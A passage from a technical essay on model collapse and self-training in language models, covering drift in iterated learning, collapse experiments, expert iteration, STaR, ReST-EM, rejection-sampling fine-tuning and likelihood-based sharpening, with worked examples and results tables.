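In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths likewise used models to show how cultural transmission can amplify a very small bias towards regularity. According to *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, the strength of a learning bias may then be unrelated to how strongly it shows up across languages. But picking the best language doesn't always exaggerate a bias. In the example, with one utterance instead of two, no ties occur and the chain spends equal time in each language.

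A self-trained model also has something like a prior, because its architecture, starting weights and training procedure make some outputs easier to learn than others. Drawing at a temperature of 1 resembles Griffiths and Kalish's learners sampling a language, and drawing at a low temperature resembles them picking the most probable one. The comparison is loose, because those learners choose among whole languages while a model chooses among answers. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) also notes that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

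The collapse proofs assume exact fitting, which means the learner rules out any answer it has not seen. A learner whose prior gives every answer some weight keeps reintroducing lost answers, so the loop can settle into a balance between losing answers and regaining them. *Neutral evolution* (2011) discusses a model of this kind by Reali and Griffiths, which combines Bayesian learning with the mathematics of drift. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* also predicts that generations of learners can stabilise on a structured dataset instead of degrading, although its theory does not yet cover the nonlinear networks used in practice.

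Whether the output has to be useful matters too. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts earlier findings that chains of learners produce degenerate languages when nobody needs to use them to communicate, and structured, expressive ones when somebody does. In self-training, an outside check plays a role similar to that need to communicate.

### The first collapse experiments

Shumailov and colleagues use "model collapse" to mean the whole process of degradation across generations of models. Early in the process, models lose the tail of the original distribution. Later, they converge to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. Of the three causes they give, only finite sampling is drift; the other two are models that cannot represent the data and imperfect training procedures.

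Their main language experiment used OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations became the next model's training set. They measured perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average log-loss per token, so a perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of an even choice among 20 tokens. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 over the generations, but it rose only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

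Later models' outputs narrowed towards text that the original model gave a high probability, but they also included some text that the original would almost never produce. For example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

This experiment is weaker evidence for drift than readers might infer from the theorems printed beside it. The continuations came from a five-way beam search, which looks for a highly probable text by keeping the five best partial ones at each step, so the samples were strongly biased. However, every prompt was real Wikipedia text, so the loop still included human data even in the run with no original training data. A penalty on repeated phrases did not help, and perplexity doubled.

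### A larger model and a billion tokens

Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) repeated the loop with OLMo-2, a family of open language models, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. In some runs it wrote each text without a prompt, and in others it started from 3 or 64 tokens of the original corpus.

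The models slowly got worse. The table shows the runs with empty prompts. The score is an average over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

| Round | 7B score | 7B perplexity | 13B score | 13B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9 | 11.0 | 65.3 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 11.3 | 64.5 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 11.7 | 64.2 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 11.8 | 63.6 | 10.2 |

Training the 7B model in the same way on a billion tokens of real text raised its score to 60.6, so the training recipe was not the problem. Training on real text left the 13B model's score unchanged at 65.3.

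Drift is unlikely to explain such a general decline. A pattern that occurs once in a million tokens will appear about 1,000 times in a sample of a billion, give or take 3%. Three rounds of such errors would leave it almost as common as before. Only patterns about as rare as one in a billion tokens are at serious risk of vanishing in a single round. A loss of rare facts would fit the 7B model's results, where the largest drop, from 29.0 to 26.0, was on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall. But the 13B model's score fell more on a reading test than on Natural Questions, so the two models' results are not consistent.

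Nakamura and colleagues measured diversity by how similar the generated texts were to each other, and found no consistent relation between similarity and the scores. That measure averages over all pairs of texts, so it could easily miss changes in the tail. The researchers instead blame the quality of the text. When GPT-4o compared generated texts with real ones as training data, it chose the 7B model's text in 11% of comparisons in the first round and 1.4% in the third.

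Another experiment filtered the 7B model's outputs by their perplexity under the model itself. The model wrote three billion tokens, and the filter kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. After one round, the scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, against 59.9 for the base model, so the filter at best avoided the loss in score without bringing a gain.

### Which sentence structures go first

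Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, tested whether the rarest features of language vanish first as the tail thins out. The study used five models of 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In each round, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and trained on them once. Ten rounds gave eleven generations to compare. Liu chose 17 features beforehand and ranked them from 0 to 3 by structural depth, roughly the number of nested grammatical relations each one needs. Words like "however" have depth 0, and passives and questions have depth 2.

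In GPT-2, connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled, while passives fell by 56% and question marks by 92%. On average, features of depth 0 rose by 25% and those of depth 2 fell by 47%. Across all five models, depth predicted the rate of decline moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.54, while a feature's starting frequency predicted it weakly, at 0.23. When GPT-2 trained on 3,000 fresh human texts per round instead, the relation to depth disappeared.

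The depth account is weaker than the pooled figures suggest. In GPT-2 alone, the correlation is 0.37 and not statistically significant. In the largest model, features of depth 2 and 3 barely changed on average, while surface features more than quadrupled. All 32 prompts began plain statements, which made questions less likely from the start. Exclamation marks, which have depth 0, fell by 99% in GPT-2.

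Sampling noise cannot account for changes of this size. GPT-2 samples contain about 5.6 passives per 1,000 tokens, so the 768,000 tokens in a round contain about 4,300. If passives occur independently, chance alone would shift that number by about 1.5% in one round and 5% over ten.

Biased drawing doesn't explain the direction of the changes either, though it is a better candidate because Liu drew at a temperature of 0.9 with top-p and top-k limits. When GPT-2 always takes the most likely next token, it produces more than twice as many passives as in ordinary sampling and almost no connecting words, so a push toward likely tokens should have moved these features in the opposite direction. In a shorter comparison of five generations without truncation, features of depth 2 still fell by 27% and shallower ones by about 11%, which suggests that the fitting step is responsible.

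The sampling rule also included a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely once the text has used it. This penalty discourages the reuse of common words like "was" and "by", which passives need. By the last generation, 98 of every 100 consecutive words in GPT-2's texts were distinct, up from 89. The penalty may therefore have caused part of the pattern, but none of Liu's alternative settings changed only the penalty.

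### Forecasting the loss from one generation

*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) can partly separate losses caused by drift from losses caused by the model's own errors. It forecasts the chance of losing a rare group after six rounds, whereas earlier theory, such as Alemohammad and colleagues' *Self-consuming generative models go mad* (2023), mapped which loops remain stable in the long run when sampling is biased.

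Their main image test used small pictures of T-shirts and bags, and 20% of the reference pictures were bags. Each training set had 128 pictures, some fresh and the rest from the previous model. They counted a run as a failure if the share of typical bags in the sixth model's output was below half its reference value.

Given the previous model's output proportions, the number of rare examples in the next training set follows an exact probability law. How a model will respond to a training set is not known in advance, so the researchers trained many models for a single generation on sets with different numbers of bags and recorded what each produced. They made the forecast by combining the probability law with these responses, round after round.

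They compared the full forecast with a calculation that assumes each model copies the proportions in its training set, which amounts to drift plus fresh data. With 8 fresh pictures per round, 42% of the actual runs failed. The copying calculation predicted 22% and the full forecast predicted 35%. With 72 fresh pictures, 8.9% failed, and the two predictions were 3.7% and 10.9%, respectively. Even with training sets this small, drift alone would have produced at most about half of the failures.

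In another condition, they added random noise to the generated pictures before training on them. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its reference value. Typical bags had blurred, and some T-shirts had blurred enough to be classified as bags, so the number of bags alone would not have revealed the loss.

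On simpler two-dimensional data, the forecasts for nine of ten kinds of generative model were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. The forecast for the tenth, a standard version of the DDIM image sampler, was off by 16.4 points. The sampler's errors built up from generation to generation, and by the sixth generation 47% of its samples on the rare side were outliers. The forecasts were based on single generations, so they could not account for errors that appear only over several.

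### What carries over to a filtered loop

Filtered self-training also trains on samples from the latest model, so rare answers can disappear by chance, and any bias in how the samples are drawn can compound over repeated rounds. Zelikman and colleagues introduced such a bias by using the model's most likely workings for each addition problem, the extreme case of low-temperature sampling.

However, the sample size that matters is often much smaller. A collapse experiment pools thousands of texts, while a self-training loop may keep only a handful of answers to each question. If it kept four and fitted them exactly, drift would remove a quarter of the remaining diversity on that question each round, and about three quarters of the original diversity after five rounds. Filtering speeds up drift by shrinking the sample. A loop that draws 2,000 answers and keeps 5% of them drifts as fast as one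 that draws 100 and keeps them all.

Two things counteract this loss of rare answers. A network trained on thousands of questions does not memorise the answers to each one separately, so what it learns on one question can restore variety on another. Many loops also run for only a few rounds, and often restart training from the base model each round, as Zelikman and colleagues did.

The larger difference is that an outside check adds information. It favours correct answers whether or not they are common, and when enough samples are kept, this effect outweighs drift. Nakamura and colleagues similarly think that published successes are probably due more to human-designed pipelines than to the model refining itself.

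Without such information, a fall in entropy at constant accuracy could have several causes. Sumit and colleagues saw this pattern in their unfiltered loop, and drift on individual questions would produce it. Truncated sampling or repeated fitting could also produce it, and distinguishing between those two requires an experiment with truncation turned off.

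## Keeping answers that pass an outside check

The main self-training procedures that use an outside check differ in how they obtain candidate answers and how many they keep. In practice, fitting is inexact and samples are limited, so these differences determine how much variety remains among the correct answers, even when the check is perfect.

### How search improves on the model's own answers

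Expert iteration gets its answers from a tree search, which can find moves that the network itself would almost never play. In the Hex experiments of Anthony and colleagues, the search simulated 10,000 games from a position before choosing a move. It recorded how often it had tried each move and how often that move had led to a win, and it favoured moves that had won often or that it had rarely tried. Each move $a$ also received a bonus based on the network:

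$$100\cdot\frac{\hat\pi(a)}{n(a)+1}.$$

Here $\hat\pi(a)$ is the network's probability for the move, after a temperature adjustment, and $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. For a move with a probability of 50%, the bonus is 50 before the first try, 0.5 after 99 tries and 0.005 after 9,999. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the choice of moves depends on the network in early simulations and on the results of the simulated games in later ones.

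The search tries every move at least once, so a good move can collect most of the visits even if the network gave it a one-in-a-million chance. A loop that only samples would need about a million draws to find that move once. The extra information comes from the rules of Hex, which determine who won each simulated game, so the search in effect runs an outside check thousands of times for each answer.

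The network in turn makes the search much stronger. Search guided by the network won 97% of its games against plain search, while plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. Later networks, playing without search, were stronger than the search-based experts from earlier in training, and the players still seemed to be improving when training ended.

AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), used the same approach for chess, shogi and Go, with 800 simulations per move. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), the search improves on the network because it concentrates visits on the moves with the highest estimated values. This works only if the estimates are accurate enough, because the network learns the search's mistakes wherever the estimates are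 wrong.

Expert iteration can also narrow a player's choice of moves. AlphaZero's network learns to match the search's visit counts $N(a)$ raised to a power, which *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) writes as

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;N(a)^{1/\tau}.$$

In AlphaZero's search, the bonus for a move is proportional to the network's probability divided by one plus the number of visits. If two moves are equally good, the search evens out their bonuses, so their visits end up roughly in proportion to the network's probabilities. With $\tau=1$ the network then relearns the ratio it already had, much as it would under a perfect check. With $\tau=0.5$ the ratio squares in every round, and the less likely move soon disappears. AlphaZero chose moves in its training games in proportion to visits, which corresponds to $\tau=1$. It also added random noise to the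 network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search also tried neglected moves.

Most self-training of language models doesn't use search. The model writes complete solutions and the check tests their final answers, so the loop can only select among solutions the model already produces.

### The hint in self-taught reasoning

In Zelikman and colleagues' loop, problems the model answered wrongly contributed nothing to training, so the model stopped improving once it no longer solved new training problems. They added the hinted retry, which they call rationalisation, to get past this point. In the training data, the resulting working appears as if the model had found it without the hint.

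Bayes' rule shows why a hint could help. If $r$ is a working and $y^*$ is the correct answer, then

$$p(r\mid y^*)=\frac{p(r)\,p(y^*\mid r)}{p(y^*)}.$$

The right side describes the workings that the filter keeps, those that reach $y^*$, when the model draws without a hint. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it needs 100 unhinted draws on average to find one such working. A model that used the hint perfectly would produce one on the first attempt. Real models don't, because a model that has seen the answer can write a working that does not support that answer.

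Hints improved GPT-J's score on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday matters. The model scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples, 68.8% after self-training without hints and 72.5% after self-training with them. Hints also raised the share of training questions the loop could use from 70% to 87%.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% over 36 rounds. Ten more rounds with hints raised it only to 10.7%, because the hints led to correct answers on just another 0.5% of the training problems. GPT-2 was too weak to start improving, even on addition.

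Many later versions drop the hint and sample more solutions instead. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, report that in preliminary experiments the hint led to many more solutions that reached the correct answer through incorrect reasoning. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, dropped the hint for mathematics because it lowered accuracy.

### Many draws and a single round

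Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws many solutions per problem and usually runs for one round. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Each fine-tuned model then wrote 100 solutions to every training problem at a temperature of 0.7. The filter removed solutions with a wrong final answer or a wrong calculation and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. The researchers then trained the original LLaMA models on the remaining solutions and the human-written ones.

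| | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after human solutions only | 35.9% | 43.0% | 54.6% |
| Accuracy after adding the model's own | 41.7% | 49.1% | 54.5% |
| Correct solutions per 100 draws | 53.3 | 62.5 | 88.7 |
| Distinct solutions per problem | 5.25 | 5.26 | 2.78 |

The largest model, with 33B parameters, solved the training problems most often, but it found the fewest distinct solutions and did not improve when trained on them. The counts of distinct solutions must include the human-written one, because a single sample from the 7B model already gives an average of 1.17 per problem. The 33B model therefore found fewer than two new solutions per problem in 100 attempts.

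Yuan and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the first fine-tuning step, in which the 33B model overfitted the training set. Raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the number of distinct solutions to 4.77, with 82.4 correct draws. Much of the narrowing therefore happened before self-training began, which left little new material to train on.

### Expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues ran a similar procedure for several rounds with PaLM 2, a family of Google language models. They trained on 7,500 competition questions from MATH and 2,342 programming tasks from APPS. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions per MATH problem or 64 per APPS problem. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem and fine-tuned the original model on them.

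They call the method ReST-EM, after expectation-maximisation, a statistical technique that alternates between two steps. It gives a short proof that the loop raises accuracy. Let $c$ be the probability that model $p$ answers a question correctly, and let $q$ be any distribution that contains only correct answers. Then

$$\ln c\;\ge\;-D(q\,\|\,p),$$

with equality when $q$ is the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers. The filter produces exactly that $q$, which is the expectation step. Log-loss training then moves to a new model $p'$ with a smaller divergence $D(q\,\|\,p')$, which is the maximisation step. The new accuracy $c'$ satisfies

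$$\ln c'\;\ge\;-D(q\,\|\,p')\;\ge\;-D(q\,\|\,p)=\ln c,$$

so accuracy on the question cannot fall. Nothing in the argument rewards variety among the correct answers.

The proof covers only the training questions, and the gains on new questions ended early. With the largest PaLM 2 model on MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round. Test accuracy was about 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. One round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so the extra rounds added at most 1.6 points over drawing more samples. On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH.

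### Diversity from round to round

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, tracked how varied the solutions were after each round. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K and on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems. In each round, the model wrote 96 solutions per training problem at a temperature of 1. They discarded wrong solutions and exact duplicates, added the rest to the data from earlier rounds, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the combined data. They stopped when accuracy on validation problems levelled off.

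Models first trained on human solutions to GSM8K improved for two rounds, the smaller from 41% to 48% and the larger from 48% to 53%. Models trained without human solutions improved for four or five rounds. The smaller model rose from 5% to 31% on GSM8K and from 6% to 58% on SVAMP. The larger rose from 3% to 40% on GSM8K and from 5% to 69% on SVAMP.

In the runs without human solutions, two measures of diversity rose over the first two rounds, when accuracy was also growing fastest. One counted solutions as different if their text differed at all, and the other only if their sequence of calculations differed. After that, the variety of calculations levelled off and in some cases fell slightly, while accuracy still rose slowly. The larger model's wording kept getting more varied until almost every sample was unique.

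This loop therefore broadened the solutions at first and later narrowed them only mildly. Havrilla and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can write more distinct correct solutions to the same problem. Removing duplicates probably helped too. If a common solution turns up 60 times and a rare one three times, each enters the training set once, and a model that fit the set exactly would produce them equally often. But the rule removed only exact copies, so ten wordings of the same calculation would all stay in. That would explain why the larger model's wording became more varied while its calculations did not.

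They interpret the late decline as the start of overfitting to accuracy. They also conclude that the models explored little beyond what they could already produce after light training on human solutions, as one would expect from a loop without search.

### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

These loops pool the kept solutions from thousands of problems. If a model draws 32 solutions per problem, a problem it solves 90% of the time yields about 29 correct ones. A problem it solves 3% of the time yields one on average, and none in 38% of rounds.

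The expectation-maximisation proof treats each problem separately and gives every problem's correct answers the same total weight. Pooling the answers instead weights each problem by how often the model solves it. The first small step of training on pooled data raises average accuracy as fast as possible. With equal weights, that step would raise the average logarithm of accuracy as fast as possible, so an improvement from 1% to 2% would count as much as one from 45% to 90%. ReST-EM compromises by keeping at most ten solutions per problem, which reduces the imbalance in the example from 29:1 to 10:1.

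Koh and colleagues measured the imbalance with Llama 3.2 3B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Over ten rounds, the loop trained on easy questions 10 to 13 times and on hard ones once or twice. Across six datasets, 91% of the problems in the most-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later, and 72% of those in the least-trained quarter were still in theirs. If hard problems need methods that easy ones do not, the model gets little practice with those methods.

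A small number of draws misses a problem's rare solutions. The 7B model of Yuan and colleagues produced 2.93 distinct solutions per problem after 25 draws, 3.94 after 50 and 5.25 after 100, so each doubling added only about one. Zelikman and colleagues drew only the most likely working, so they kept at most one solution per problem. A model that fit these solutions exactly would lose all variety on those problems in one round.

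### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A check on the final answer also passes flawed reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. Suppose a question has five options, and sound reasoning always leads to the right one while flawed reasoning leads to it 20% of the time. If the model reasons soundly on half of its attempts, 17% of the kept attempts contain flawed reasoning. On a harder question, where it reasons soundly on only 5% of attempts, 79% of the kept attempts do.

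Giving hard problems more weight therefore brings in more bad reasoning. Koh and colleagues had GPT-4o label samples of 100 kept workings on four datasets, and found that favouring hard problems increased the rate of flawed workings by 9% on average. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced the hint with extra draws at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, the model also reached more correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and its workings on addition became nonsensical. Later researchers drew successfully at temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0, but they used stronger models.

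*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, flawed workings that reach the right answer disappear over repeated rounds. Its simplest case has two questions, each with one correct intermediate result and one correct answer. If the model gets each of the two steps right 60% of the time, it gets both right in 36% of attempts. In another 16%, it makes two mistakes that cancel out, moving to the other question's intermediate result and then back to the right answer. The filter keeps both groups, which make up 52% of attempts, so 31% of the workings it keeps are flawed.

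After exact fitting, the model takes each step correctly $36/52=69\%$ of the time. The odds of a correct step have risen from 1.5 to 2.25, and they square again in every later round. The flawed share of the kept data falls from 31% to 16%, then 4%, then 0.2%.

The general theorem gives the same outcome for any number of steps and any fixed number of possible results per step. It requires the model to start better than chance at every step, or at every step but one. If two steps start at chance, the loop produces no improvement. The proof also assumes that training reproduces the kept data exactly, that all wrong results of a step are equally likely, and that each step depends only on the previous step's result.

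That last assumption is essential. In the example, the second step starts from the intermediate result and cannot use the question. Training on the other question's correct solutions makes the model continue to that question's answer, so a mistake in the first step increasingly leads to a wrong final answer, which the filter rejects. If the second step can also use the question, one round of training teaches the model to reach the right answer from either intermediate result. Every solution then passes the filter, and 31% remain flawed in all later rounds.

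Chang and colleagues analyze this case and reply that language models mostly rely on the last few steps in practice. But a model that can read the whole question need not behave that way. The theorem is better evidence that flawed reasoning can disappear than that it usually does.

They tested the theory on three small models, including GPT-2, and restricted each model's input to the previous step. The flawed share fell over the rounds as predicted, but accuracy rose faster than the theory allows. GPT-2 gave the most frequent steps a higher probability than their share of its training data. Because those steps were mostly correct, this sharpening raised accuracy. It also improved some steps in runs where the theorem predicts no change. Higher sampling temperatures slowed the convergence, so the default temperature of 0.5 probably also contributed to the faster rise.

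### Choosing what to draw and what to keep

Koh and colleagues designed AdaSTaR to train on problems more evenly. It first selects the problems that have gone unused the longest, and among those, the ones the model solved least often at the last attempt. A second rule, a curriculum, repeats more of the easier problems while the model is still weak. The table compares the two rules with random selection. The first column is the standard deviation of how often each problem entered training. The last column leaves out CLadder, a dataset on causal reasoning.

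| Selection of problems | Spread in training frequency | Accuracy, six datasets | Accuracy without CLadder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.72 | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| First rule only | 1.44 | 68.3% | 71.5% |
| Both rules | 1.45 | 77.8% | 74.2% |

The large loss from more even training alone comes almost entirely from CLadder, where accuracy fell from 94.2% to 52.4%. Several other versions of the loop also finished near 53% on that dataset, so the drop may be due more to CLadder than to balancing. On the other five datasets the loss is less than a point, and adding the curriculum turns it into a gain of two points.

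The evidence on whether more draws per problem help is mixed. Koh and colleagues remark that more draws do not necessarily improve performance, and on four of their datasets a version with five draws did worse than one with two, but the five-draw version also went without the hint. On the two mathematics datasets, where neither version used the hint, five draws did better than two, with 77.0% against 74.6% on GSM8K and 75.0% against 74.0% on SVAMP. When Havrilla and colleagues cut their draws from 96 to 4, the loop took more rounds but far fewer draws in total, and finished only a few points lower.

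Removing duplicates made little difference to accuracy in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, although it helped three of four models and saved training time. But it also gives a flawed solution that appears once as much weight as a sound one that appears 50 times. Combining solutions from several models helped far more. Four LLaMA models with 7 or 13 billion parameters together supplied 12.84 distinct solutions per problem, and training on these raised the 7B model's accuracy to 49.3%, compared with 41.7% when it trained only on its own. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes two other remedies. One uses edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, to keep the solutions diverse. The other increases the share of successful solutions to harder questions.

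All these rules still throw away the wrong solutions. V-STaR, a 2024 method by Hosseini and colleagues, uses them to train a second model that judges solutions and picks the best of several at test time. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) puts some wrong solutions back into the training text. Each example can contain wrong attempts, prompts to reflect on them, and then a correct solution. Problems that produce frequent and varied errors have more wrong attempts in their examples. This method outperformed ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning on several mathematics benchmarks, especially on hard problems. But the errors came from a teacher model, so it is unknown whether the method would preserve variety when a model trains on its own errors for many rounds.

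## Keeping answers that the model itself prefers

Without an answer key or a test suite, a self-training loop can score each answer by the likelihood the model assigns to it. Suppose a calibrated model gives three answers to each of many questions, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the first answer is right on 50% of the questions, the second on 30% and the third on 20%. In each round, the filter keeps each answer with a probability proportional to its likelihood, and training makes the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the kept answers exactly.

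How quickly the model's answers concentrate depends on which version of the model scores them. If the base model scores every round, each round multiplies an answer's probability by its base probability, so after $t$ rounds the answer's probability is proportional to its base probability raised to the power $1+t$. If the latest model scores instead, each round squares the current probabilities before they are renormalized, so the power is $2^t$.

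| Rounds | Frozen scorer: top answer | Accuracy | Confidence | Updated scorer: top answer | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 38% | 50% | 38% | 38% |
| 1 | 66% | 42% | 50% | 66% | 42% | 50% |
| 2 | 78% | 45% | 64% | 87% | 47% | 76% |
| 3 | 87% | 47% | 76% | 98% | 50% | 97% |

Accuracy here is the chance that a sampled answer is right. At the start it is $0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2=0.38$, because the model gives each answer as often as that answer is right. After three rounds with an updated scorer, the model nearly always gives the top answer, which is right half the time. Accuracy can't exceed 50% because no answer is right more often.

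Confidence is the average probability the model gives to the answer it draws. It also starts at 38%, but it can rise all the way to 100% because no step of the loop compares it with the truth. The model ends up 97% confident and 50% accurate. The loop does harm when the base model's most likely answer is wrong. If the second most likely answer is the right one, the chance of giving it falls from 30% to 1.7%.

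The possible gain is the accuracy of the top answer minus the accuracy of a sampled one. It is 12 points at the start and less than half a point after three rounds with an updated scorer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, expect a self-scored loop to help as long as a gap of this kind remains. They call it the generation–verification gap, and it is also called the solver–verifier gap. In the example, the gap closes because the solver's accuracy rises to match the verifier's, which never improves.

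### How many draws sharpening needs

Huang and colleagues worked out how much sampling it takes to sharpen a model. Let $y^*(x)$ be the base model's likeliest answer to the prompt $x$. They call a model $\hat\pi$ $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

$$\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\big]\ge 1-\epsilon.$$

In words, the model gives the likeliest answer a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a share $\epsilon$ of prompts.

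Pushing that probability above one half is often enough. Each beginning of an answer is at least as probable as the whole answer. If the whole answer has a probability above one half, each of its tokens must therefore have a probability above one half given the tokens before it. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, then returns the whole answer. It can miss the answer when the probability is below one half, as in the earlier example, where the most likely answer had a probability of 40%.

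The main cost is finding the likeliest answer in the first place. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coverage coefficient:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

An answer with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ draws on average to appear, so $C$ is the average number of draws needed to see the most likely answer once. In the three-answer example, $C$ is 2. A few difficult prompts can dominate $C$. If 99% of prompts need 2 draws and 1% need 10,000, $C$ is about 102.

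Their simplest algorithm draws $N$ answers to each prompt, keeps the most likely one, and fine-tunes the model on it. Let $p$ be the probability of drawing the model's most likely answer to a prompt, and let $C$ be the average of $1/p$ over prompts. Then $1/p$ can exceed $C/\epsilon$ on at most a share $\epsilon$ of prompts. On the others, $p$ is at least $\epsilon/C$, so the chance of missing that answer in $N$ draws is at most $e^{-N\epsilon/C}$. With $N=(C/\epsilon)\ln(1/\delta)$, this chance is at most $\delta$. For $C=10$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.5$, that takes about 70 draws per prompt.

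Fine-tuning also needs enough prompts to identify the right model among those that training could produce. Let $|\Pi|$ be the number of those models. For a fixed $\delta$ and a fixed chance of failure, the algorithm succeeds with a total number of draws of order

$$\frac{C\,\ln|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, any method that only draws answers from the base model and reads off their likelihoods needs more draws when coverage is poor. The lower bound assumes the same number of draws for every prompt. Adapting the number to the prompt reduces the factor $1/\epsilon^2$ to $1/\epsilon$, because the extra draws can go to prompts where the likeliest answer is rare.

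For long answers, $C$ can be as large as the number of possible texts, which grows exponentially with length. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can make the number of draws needed independent of $C$. The algorithm XPO keeps updating the model it draws from and adds a bonus for exploring, so it doesn't rely on the base model happening to produce the most likely answer. The number of draws then depends on how hard the set of possible models is to explore. For models whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, up to a normalising constant, the number grows polynomially with $d$, while best-of-$N$ training can need exponentially many draws.

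This guarantee requires the most likely answer to be more probable than every other answer by a fixed factor. When two answers are nearly tied, reinforcement learning gives them almost the same reward, whereas best-of-$N$ picks the more likely one however small the difference. Huang and colleagues also concede that the linear case is stylised, since anyone who knew such a model's parameters could sharpen it by multiplying them all by a constant.

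### Training on the likeliest of fifty answers

Huang and colleagues first tested the likelihood score without any training. They sampled 50 answers per question from each of seven models, on six tasks in mathematics, science and logic, and took the answer with the highest likelihood score as the final one. This was more accurate than a single ordinary sample for every combination of model and task. The results were mixed compared with greedy decoding, although each model improved on at least one task. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

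They then fine-tuned models on the selected answers, using combinations that had looked promising in the first test. The table shows the gain in accuracy over greedy decoding with the base model.

| Model | Task | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini | MATH | 19.2% |
| Phi3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logic) | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% |
| Phi3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8% |

A relative gain of 19% would take a model from 40% to about 48%. The results are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. The gain for Mistral-7B is also uncertain, with an error of 5.6 points. That model was recovering from an initial drop for about 90% of its training steps.

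The method failed when a model, such as Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, was so weak on a task that its likelihoods were a poor guide to correctness. It also failed when the likelihood score favoured short answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. A 200-token solution with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of less than one in a billion, while a five-token guess at 0.5 per token has about 3%. When GPT-3.5 answered GSM8K questions, selecting by likelihood favoured answers that left out the reasoning, and accuracy fell as the number of draws rose.

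Dividing the log-likelihood by the answer's length generally gave larger gains, as did taking a majority vote on the final result. Selecting answers by score still missed many correct ones. With 50 draws, most models produced at least one correct answer to most questions.

### More accuracy without more information

One objection is that this kind of self-training should not work. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing data cannot add information about anything outside it. The trained model is computed from the base model, a set of prompts and some random numbers, so it cannot contain more information about the right answers than those did.

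Huang and colleagues accept this and reply that the gain is computational. The number 8,633 already determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but writing them down spares anyone who needs them the work of factoring. Similarly, self-training searches once for the base model's most likely answer and stores it in the weights, so later users get it from a single sample.

The reply also implies that self-training helps little where the search is easy. If each answer in the three-answer example is a single token, greedy decoding with the base model already gives 50% accuracy without further training. Three rounds of self-training reach the same accuracy but leave the model badly calibrated.

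### The power distribution

Reinforcement learning can optimise the same likelihood score. As Korbak and Perez showed, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ the best model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If the reward $r(y)$ is the base model's log-likelihood, this becomes

$$\pi_\alpha(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=1+\frac{1}{\beta}.$$

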